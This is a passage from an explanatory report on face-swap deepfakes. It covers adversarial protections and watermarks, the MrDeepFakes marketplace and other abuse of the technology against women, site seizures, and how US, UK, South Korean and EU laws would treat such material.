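The person in the target video can also protect the footage, so that the swap comes out damaged. However, someone swapping a face into a video usually trains the network on frames of that video, so the network can adapt to the protective changes. *OGAN* addresses this problem.

OGAN trains a protecting network against a face-swapping autoencoder. The protecting network changes pixel values in the frames by at most 2, and the autoencoder keeps training on the altered frames. For each frame, OGAN picks a small random rotation and shift, and rewards the protecting network when the autoencoder draws the face in that wrong position. The protected video looks normal, but the face in the swapped version jumps around from frame to frame.

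The developers protected 444 frames of one video, out of about 5,000 pictures of the filmed person. The swapped video changed 6.1% more from frame to frame than a swap of the original video when they included those frames in training, and 18.4% more when they left them out. The effect on a model that inserted a different person was only 1.8%. They describe the distortions as highly noticeable, but report no test with viewers and no results for compressed video.

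### Objections and replies

The most serious problem is that once somebody has copied a protected photograph, its owner cannot improve the protection, but the person who copied it can wait for a better model. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues describe this in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021). They studied Fawkes, which has been downloaded more than 500,000 times, and LowKey, two programs that alter photographs to mislead face recognition. The same problem applies to face swapping, and pictures posted before the protection existed have none.

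Protection may not need to cover every picture. *FakeTracer* still recognised 80% of swaps when a quarter of the source person's pictures were unmarked. But many adults have years of unprotected pictures online, and the FacePoison test that altered only a fifth of the faces suggests that protecting just the new ones may achieve very little. People with few public pictures, such as young children, have the most to gain. Zhu and colleagues also argue that a protection slows forgers down even if somebody eventually defeats it.

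Another objection is that a protection tuned to one program often fails against others, and the evidence on this is mixed. Landmark Breaker hardly transfers, and FacePoison transfers mainly between finders with the same base network. LPID's developers tuned it on one network, but three other designs trained on the protected pictures also identified the right person less than 10% of the time. LPID may transfer better because it simulates resizing the face, a step that every recognition system needs, while the other two exploit the workings of particular finders.

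Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective changes to pictures, that processing meant to remove the changes can also weaken many of these protections.

One-photo swappers need no training set of the person, so there is none to spoil. Several recent defences instead disturb the identity embedding that these programs take from the photograph. *FaceSwapGuard* (2025) does this with a stand-in recognition network and reports success against swappers that its developers had no access to. *ID-Eraser* alters the embedding and then uses a generator to redraw a natural-looking photograph from it. Its developers point out that many earlier defences protect the target image, although a swap exploits the source person's identity. Two other methods target diffusion models. VoidFace, from *Safeguarding Facial Identity against Diffusion-based Face Swapping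 via Cascading Pathway Disruption* (2026), attacks face finding, identity extraction and generation together. FaceDefense, from *Beauty and the Beast* (2026), edits facial features to hide the distortion that strong protection causes.

FacePoison can also block the face-detection step in one-photo swappers. When Zhu and colleagues protected the source person's photograph, SimSwap's output had an average SSIM of 42% to 90%, depending on the face detector. When they protected the target frame, it was 14% to 31%. The higher scores do not mean that the source person was poorly protected, because a program that fails to extract the source person's identity can still draw a clean face that looks like somebody else, and SSIM will be high.

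The larger difficulty is that a one-photo swapper needs only one unprotected picture, so a person could protect hundreds of photographs and still be exposed by one that a friend posted. A single unprotected picture matters far less with a shared-encoder model.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that platforms apply protection to every upload, which could make it more complete. There is little sign so far that platforms are doing this. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 34 methods that protect pictures against existing generators, including face swappers, and found no evidence of sustained use for any of them. Only three had outside tests that went beyond asking people for their opinions.

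### Labels and watermarks from the software

Unlike the methods above, which the people in the pictures must use themselves, provenance labels and generator watermarks rely on whoever makes the image. A provenance label is a signed record, stored with a file, of which camera or program produced it and how it was edited. A generator watermark is a hidden pattern that software puts into everything it makes.

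*Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models* (2020) describes a watermark that a developer can build into an image generator. The developer hides a code in the training pictures, and the code then appears in every image the model generates. If each model has a different code, a checker can tell which one produced an image. *FakeTracer* built on the same idea but found that the 2020 method detected no face swaps. That method was designed for generators that start from random noise, whereas a face-swapping network first compresses each picture with an encoder, which tends to destroy the code.

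A watermark of this kind could cover everyone without any effort on their part, as long as the developer controls the software. A company that runs a face-swapping service on its own computers has this control because its users receive only the finished video, but developers of freely copied programs do not. DeepFaceLab, for example, is open source, so anyone who downloads it can change the code. If a future version added a watermark, users could delete that step, share the altered copy or stay with an older version. DeepFaceLab's owner has archived the project, so there may be no future version. Each user also trains a separate model at home, so no central developer can put a code into the training pictures. Laws that require labels on synthetic media have the same limitation, since they cannot alter copies that people already have.

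A video without a label may therefore be genuine, or it may come from a program that doesn't add one. Zhang and colleagues note that screenshots, compression and reposting can also remove evidence of origin, and that attackers may forge a watermark to misrepresent where an image came from. They suggest using such signals to prompt labelling or human review, not to reach an automatic verdict.

Labels on genuine recordings avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on the forger's cooperation. A politician's office could sign the original footage of a speech, and anyone with a suspicious version could compare the two. This helps only when a genuine recording exists and viewers care which version is real.

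## How has it been used against people, and what do law and platforms do?

Most of the public deepfake videos that researchers have counted are pornographic, and the faces in them are almost always women's. Platforms began banning this material in 2018, and several countries now punish people for making or sharing it. But the sites that host it often reappear after a ban, and most of the laws are unclear about whether they cover a partial swap.

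### Early counts

In a 2019 count of about 15,000 deepfake videos, 96% were pornographic and the victims were almost exclusively women, according to The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*. In August 2025, 47 US state attorneys general cited a later estimate of 98% in a letter asking search engines to do more against such videos, as the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Joins Bipartisan Coalition* (2025) reports.

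Both percentages cover only what researchers could find. Pornographic sites publish and label their videos, which makes them easy to count, but nobody can count the swaps used in private messages or on video calls. The figures are therefore poor evidence about fraud or about harassment between people who know each other.

### MrDeepFakes

The best evidence on face swaps in particular comes from MrDeepFakes, the largest site for sexual deepfakes until it closed in May 2025. It combined a video site with a forum where members asked for technical help and ordered custom videos. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, collected its public text in October and November 2023 without downloading any videos. At that time, 1,880 members had uploaded 42,986 videos, with more than 1.5 billion views in total.

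Most of these videos were probably face swaps. Of the forum's 8,198 threads, 57% were in the section on tools for making deepfake videos and only 1% in the section on Stable Diffusion, which generates new pictures from text. Members also discussed "facesets", the collections of pictures of one person that a shared-encoder model trains on.

Uploaders usually named the person whose face they had inserted, which gave Han and colleagues a list of 3,803 people. They looked up the 1,942 who appeared most often, who accounted for over 95% of the videos. Of these, 95.3% were women, 58% were actors and 30% were musicians. Just over a third were American and 11% Korean. The researchers suggest that actors are common partly because so many good pictures and videos of them exist.

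The site's rules allowed only celebrities, defined as people with at least 200,000 followers on TikTok or 100,000 on one of several other networks. But 271 of the 1,942 people (14%) were far below that level, and 29 of them had no online presence at all. Two uploaders put 38 Guatemalan newscasters with little or no social media following into more than 300 videos. The true share of private people may be higher, since the researchers checked only the half of the list that appeared most often, or lower, since some people may have deleted their accounts, perhaps after finding the videos.

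Members had posted 830 requests for paid videos, and such requests had more than tripled since 2021. Only 58 posts contained a price. Prices averaged $87.50 and ranged from $1 to $1,500, and experienced members warned buyers to be suspicious of offers below $50. The price depended on how many pictures of the person were available, the quality, the difficulty of the camera angles and the deadline. Buyers needed no graphics card, training time or skill, so they avoided the practical obstacles that limited home users.

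Han and colleagues read 263 of the requests closely and found three motives: sexual gratification, power and masculinity, and a wish to contribute to the community. Some buyers described their commissions as art that other members would enjoy.

### Private people and politicians

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, read the text of 1,000 opening posts from the "Adult Requests" board on 4chan, an anonymous forum. They found that 86.1% asked for fake sexual images of a real person. Most of the victims seemed to be private individuals, and users often described them as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. Some users wanted a woman's face swapped onto someone performing a sexual act, while others wanted "nudification", which means generating a naked body for a clothed person. The study doesn't give separate figures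 for the two.

Women in politics are also targets. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 46 women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament, and four men to deepfake pornography. Some of these links were only pages advertising a nudification app beside a politician's portrait, or old search results whose content may never have existed. The researchers found fake sexual images online for eight members, all women, or roughly 3% of the women in the Parliament.

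Women are also targeted far more often than men where most requests are not openly sexual. On Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, users can offer rewards for new models. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found 321 such requests for models that imitate a real person, 289 of them for women and 31 for men. Only 24 of the 321 were openly sexual, but a model that draws a real woman in ordinary clothes can often draw her nude, so the label on a request is weak evidence of how people will use the model.

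Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro summarise earlier research in which victims suffered extortion, distress, humiliation among people they know, harassment and stalking. Posts often include identifying information, which makes stalking easier. Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg said his office knew of domestic violence cases in which partners had threatened to release deepfakes (Greig, 2026, *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*). Some victims had told the office they did not know anything could be done.

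Han and colleagues cite research showing that viewers often know the videos are fake and do not care, and that the harm to the person shown does not depend on how realistic a video is. They also identify a second group of victims, the sex workers whose bodies appear in the videos without their consent, who are the target people in a face swap. They leave the harm to this group for future research.

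### Nudification tools

Nudification apps are newer and easier to use than autoencoder face swaps, and news reports and laws often treat the two together. Unlike a face swap, nudification needs only one photograph of the victim and no footage of a second person. Her own face stays in the picture, so she is fully recognizable, and the measured alteration to her face is close to zero.

An article published by USENIX, an association for computing researchers, describes a study of 20 nudification websites as of August 2024. Most paid commissions of up to 50% to people who brought in customers. Some offered an interface that let anyone set up their own site.

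A third route is to adapt a general image generator to one person. *Deepfakes on Demand* counted 810 downloadable variants of Stable Diffusion that explicitly targeted identifiable people, 7.3% of the variants in its sample.

### Bans by forums, computing services and code hosts

Reddit banned the original forum in early 2018, and MrDeepFakes opened about a week later. According to earlier research cited by Han and colleagues, the ban made the community distrust mainstream platforms and left the new site as the only place where members felt they could get technical help with sexual deepfakes.

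Computing services can also forbid users to train the models. Google Colab, which lets people run programs on Google's processors through a web browser, banned deepfakes in 2022. But when Han and colleagues collected 25 guides and tutorial threads from MrDeepFakes in late 2023, members still relied on free processors, including Colab's. Members also drew on recent academic papers and bypassed the safeguards against abuse that developers had built into their tools.

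Code hosts have less room to act, because people can use the same program to make a film scene or an abusive video. GitHub's rules forbid projects that promote synthetic media for non-consensual intimate images, but a general face-swapping program can remain if it doesn't advertise this use. Han and colleagues describe research on an open-source deepfake tool whose main contributors refused to give technical support for sexual uses and considered this their best means of control. Their refusal probably had less effect while MrDeepFakes was offering the same help.

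Payment companies have also put pressure on sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream payment processors withdrew. Civitai also tightened its policies in anticipation of the new US law.

### Closing and seizing sites

MrDeepFakes shut down in the first week of May 2025 because, by its own account, a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, the first federal law against publishing sexual deepfakes. Nobody has confirmed that the vote led to the shutdown.

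Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested what happened on three other sites, 4chan and two pornographic sites that they do not name:

1. They counted the weekly posts in each site's section for fake or AI-made sexual images, and in its other pornographic sections, from November 2024 to September 2025.
2. They calculated a weighted mix of the other sections that had followed the same path as the deepfake section before the vote.
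3. They treated this mix as an estimate of how many posts the deepfake section would have had without the vote and the closure.
4. They repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, to see how often a gap that large appeared by chance.

| Section | Extra posts a week | Rank of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes and deepfakes | 737 | 1st of 27 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | 103 | 1st of 51 |
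| Site B, "Fakes" | 17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | 1st of 10 |

Activity did not fall overall, and three of the five sections clearly grew. The evidence that the vote and the closure caused the growth is weaker. Activity on site A started to rise in mid-March, before the vote, around a deadline for websites under the UK's Online Safety Act. 4chan was offline for 11 days in April. On site B, where users choose their own tags, some may have stopped using the "Celebrities" tag to avoid attention.

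The calculation also leaves out any posting that stopped at MrDeepFakes. Its members uploaded an average of about 145 videos a week up to late 2023. That is far fewer than the extra posts on site A alone, though a post there may hold a single picture. The study period ended before the Act's removal duty for platforms began in May 2026, so the study tested only the vote and the closure.

Authorities have since taken action against other sites. In 2024, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sued 16 websites that had received 200 million visits in six months. They made sexual images to order, so they were closer to nudification apps than to MrDeepFakes. By June 2025, ten had closed, and one company, Briver LLC, had agreed to a permanent injunction and a $100,000 penalty, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*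 (2025). Chiu's office traced some of the hidden operators through the search and payment companies the sites used, as ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites* reports.

In June 2026, U.S. federal authorities used the Take It Down Act to seize CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual pictures and videos of women, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. French investigators found about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people on CFake, TechSpot reports. Neither account gives the method used to make the images and videos.

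On 14 September 2026, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office seized the domain names of 12 more sites under a court order. The sites showed about 1,200 people, according to the office's statement, *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026). They were overwhelmingly women, and most were public figures such as actors, athletes, musicians and politicians. The people under investigation allegedly used AI tools to turn existing photos and videos into realistic sexual images, a description that fits face swaps and nudification equally well.

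The Manhattan DA's office calls this the largest known seizure of AI-generated celebrity deepfake websites. CFake showed more than ten times as many people as the seized sites, so the claim makes sense only if it refers to the number of sites. The case began when one woman complained after finding images of herself. Lane (2026) reports in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites, says many more are out there* that nobody had been charged at the time and that Bragg acknowledged many more sites were still operating.

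Seizing a domain takes away a site's address, but its files may still exist on a server that the authorities do not control. The office says it will watch for the same sites under new names. Shultz and colleagues found that search engines still listed pages from removed domains for 26 members of the European Parliament. They recommend that search engines delete every result for a domain once authorities seize it.

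### The main laws

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, including AI-made images. The maximum sentence is two years in prison when the victim is an adult. The Act also requires platforms that host user content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. It does not criminalise making an image and keeping it private.

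In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it an offence to intentionally create an intimate image of someone without consent or a reasonable belief in consent, according to Bailie's *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly. Prosecutors do not need to prove a motive. Asking someone else to make the image is an offence too, so the law would cover buyers on a forum like MrDeepFakes. Only magistrates' courts, which handle less serious crimes, can try these cases. In October 2026 the Home Office published police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on further offences that cover making or supplying the tools.

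South Korea's penalties are much heavier. According to Bailie, the maximum is seven years in prison for creating a sexual deepfake and three years for possessing, buying, saving or watching one, even without sharing it.

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned selling, supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). A separate provision bans systems that make child sexual abuse material.

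The ban applies to companies that supply the software if making such images is the system's intended purpose. It also applies if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without significant technical changes and the supplier has not taken reasonable safety measures. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small companies), according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The ban covers foreign developers who offer their services in the EU, and national authorities can take a system off the market (Euronews, 2026).

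General face swappers fall into the second situation, if anywhere. Someone can put a face on a pornographic clip with DeepFaceLab without changing the program, so the outcome is clearly foreseeable. But its owner cannot control the copies people already have. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, explains in its preamble that the duty to correct misuse depends on what is reasonable for the system, including how its developers released it, for example as open source. The ban is therefore likely to affect commercial swapping services more than the old open programs.

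### Must the picture look real, and must it look like her?

The laws differ in how much a partial swap or a label would matter. Under the US Act, an AI-made image is a digital forgery only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". In England and Wales, the image must appear to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the person. South Korea's law covers edits made to a person's face, body or voice against their will in a form that could cause sexual desire or shame, whether or not the result looks real.

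The EU's wording is broader than the US definition. Under the regulation's preamble, realism means showing a person's face, voice or body "in a credible real-life manner", even if the result doesn't fully match how the person looks. This excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies.

| Law | Main act it punishes | Must it look real? | Does a label excuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing or threatening to publish | Yes, as a picture of that person | Unclear |
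| England and Wales, creation offence | Making or requesting | It must appear to be a photo or film of the person | Probably not |
| South Korea | Making, possessing, buying, watching | No such condition | No |
| EU AI Act ban | Supplying or using the AI system | Yes, but an exact likeness is unnecessary | No |

The US definition is the hardest to reconcile with the evidence on harm. If victims suffer whether or not viewers believe a video, a rule that covers only convincing likenesses will miss some of the harm. But the rule does make it clearer to prosecutors and defendants what is illegal, and it keeps crude drawings and obvious jokes out of the criminal courts.

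### A half-swap under two laws

Suppose a man collects 2,000 pictures of his former partner, A, and puts her face into a pornographic clip of a performer, B. He sets the control halfway, so the finished face mixes A's features with B's. He adds "AI-generated" in one corner and posts the clip on an American forum, with A's first name and town in the title.

Under the Take It Down Act, a prosecutor would first have to show that A is identifiable. The Act refers to her face, likeness or another distinguishing feature shown in connection with the image. Recognition software might match the face to A, as it does with many half-and-half morphs, but her friends might hesitate. The title makes it much easier to identify her.

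The likeness is harder to prove. If the network has drawn one consistent face, a stranger may think it is real footage of somebody, but the defence could reply that it is distinguishable from a real picture of A because the jaw is partly B's. A jury might still convict if people who know A took it for her. The defence could also point to the corner text, which a reasonable person viewing the image as a whole would see. The Act's definition does not mention labels, so a court would have to decide how much weight to give the text.

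The 48-hour duty could help A even if the criminal case failed. She would send the forum a signed request, and the forum would have to judge it quickly. The Act protects platforms that remove material in good faith, so the forum has a strong reason to delete the clip. B would probably get much less help, because she performed in the original clip commercially and the Act's offence for authentic images excludes what a person voluntarily exposed in a commercial setting.

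Under the EU ban, a face can count as realistic even if it does not fully match A's. The ban depends on whether A consented, not on whether viewers are deceived, so the label makes no difference. A must still be identifiable, which the title again helps with.

According to Jarovsky, who quotes the new articles, a system falls under an exception and does not "manipulate" material if it neither increases the exposure of "any depicted intimate parts" nor changes the nature of the sexual activity. A face swap leaves the body and the acts in B's clip unchanged, so on a literal reading the man could argue that he has only edited an existing pornographic video.

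That reading fits the law's purpose badly. The preamble's examples of permitted edits are a new background, a text heading, and changes to contrast or brightness, none of which brings a new person into the scene. A was not in the original, so the swap creates a sexual depiction of her where there was none. The ban also covers systems that "generate" such images, and the network did generate the face. A regulator would therefore have good grounds to treat the swap as prohibited, although the text does not mention face swaps. According to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027. The guidelines could settle the point. B's position is again weaker, because nobody has increased her exposure.

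The ban may not apply to the man. It covers "deployers", and the AI Act's general definition leaves out people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. If he sold such videos, he would probably be a deployer. Otherwise, A would have to rely on national criminal law. An EU directive requires every member state to have laws against sharing sexual deepfakes by June 2027, and some countries go further. In the Netherlands, for example, making or possessing a sexual image of someone without their consent is already punishable by up to a year in prison.

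### Does the 48-hour rule remove too much?

A platform has two days to decide whether a removal request is valid, and it risks a penalty if it wrongly refuses. Civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned before the Act passed that platforms would delete lawful material to avoid penalties and that people could use false requests to silence critics. Detection software cannot reliably settle disputes because it makes too many errors on videos from the internet.

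Supporters can reply that a request must be signed and must state that the person believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual. Delay also harms the victim, since viewers can copy a video within hours. So far there is more evidence of too little removal than of too much. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign of takedowns on the three sites they studied, though platforms did not yet have to comply. Shultz and colleagues criticise EU law for setting no fixed deadline, and note that the UK now also requires removal within 48 hours. None of this research measures how many lawful posts platforms deleted by mistake, so the critics' main prediction remains untested.

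### Satire and free expression

Political satire often uses a recognisable face, so a ban on realistic fakes could cover it. According to the preamble, the EU ban covers only realistic images of identifiable people, and only when someone uses AI to increase nudity or explicitness without consent. A comedian can therefore still put a minister's face on a film villain. The US offence also makes an exception for matters of public concern.

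The difficult case is a realistic sexual image of a politician that carries a political message. The EU ban applies regardless of the message, so a satirist would have to use a cartoon style or leave out the nudity. This is a real restriction on speech, but realistic sexual images can push women out of public life whatever their maker intended, and the satirist has many other ways to make the same point. The EU ban seems the better balance here because it restricts one kind of image rather than a subject.

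### Anonymous offenders abroad

Criminal penalties do little if nobody knows who made a video. Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites, while the EU's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms. They also object that victims must find and report the images. They propose requiring app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars to check their customers, and having regulators act without waiting for a complaint.

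The CFake case is evidence that cross-border cooperation can work. Italian police alerted the American authorities and shared evidence with France, where police arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice on 10 June 2026, accusing him of being an administrator. The cooperation relied on the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, according to the Council of Europe's *Domain names publishing nude digital forgeries of famous women seized*. But it took three countries to reach one alleged administrator of a site with 200,000 accounts. Most people victimised by a former partner or classmate will not get an investigation of that size, though the offender is often easier to guess.

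Pressure on intermediaries doesn't require identifying each offender. Bragg said that the companies hosting the content were an important place to start. But Civitai found another way to take payments, and MrDeepFakes' users had other sites to go to. Pressure can still make a large, searchable site harder to run, and a person looking for a video of a classmate may give up sooner when no such site exists.

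### Swaps that are not sexual

Someone who puts a politician's face into a scene of bribery, or a relative's face into a video call asking for money, does not break any of the four laws above. Laws on fraud, defamation or elections may apply, but they usually depend on what the person does with the video, not on the swap.

From 2 August 2026, people in the EU must be told when they see certain AI-made or manipulated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026). Developers must also put machine-readable marks in what their systems produce, with a deadline of 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. Developers who break the marking rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

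The marking duty does not apply to systems that do not "substantially alter" the material a user supplies. A tool that only touches up skin might be exempt, but a face swapper probably would not be, even if some users chose a 10% setting, because the same program can replace a face completely.

It is less clear when a mixed face counts as a "deep fake" that the person publishing it must disclose. The AI Act defines the term as content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic, but a half-swapped face may resemble nobody in particular. *Deepfake labelling under the AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, reports that the Commission's draft guidance interpreted the category of persons as covering realistic people in general, including digital replicas and avatars. That reading would include a mixed face, but a narrower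 one might not. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, the Commission published its final, non-binding guidelines on 20 July 2026.

Denmark has proposed a different approach, using copyright law to give people new rights over their own image and voice in deepfakes. These rights would not depend on whether a video is sexual or deceives anyone. Bailie reports that people are still debating whether copyright is the right framework and whether the new rights are needed. Partial swaps would also be difficult to judge under this proposal, because a court would have to decide how much of a face belongs to the person who was filmed and how much to the person whose features the program added.
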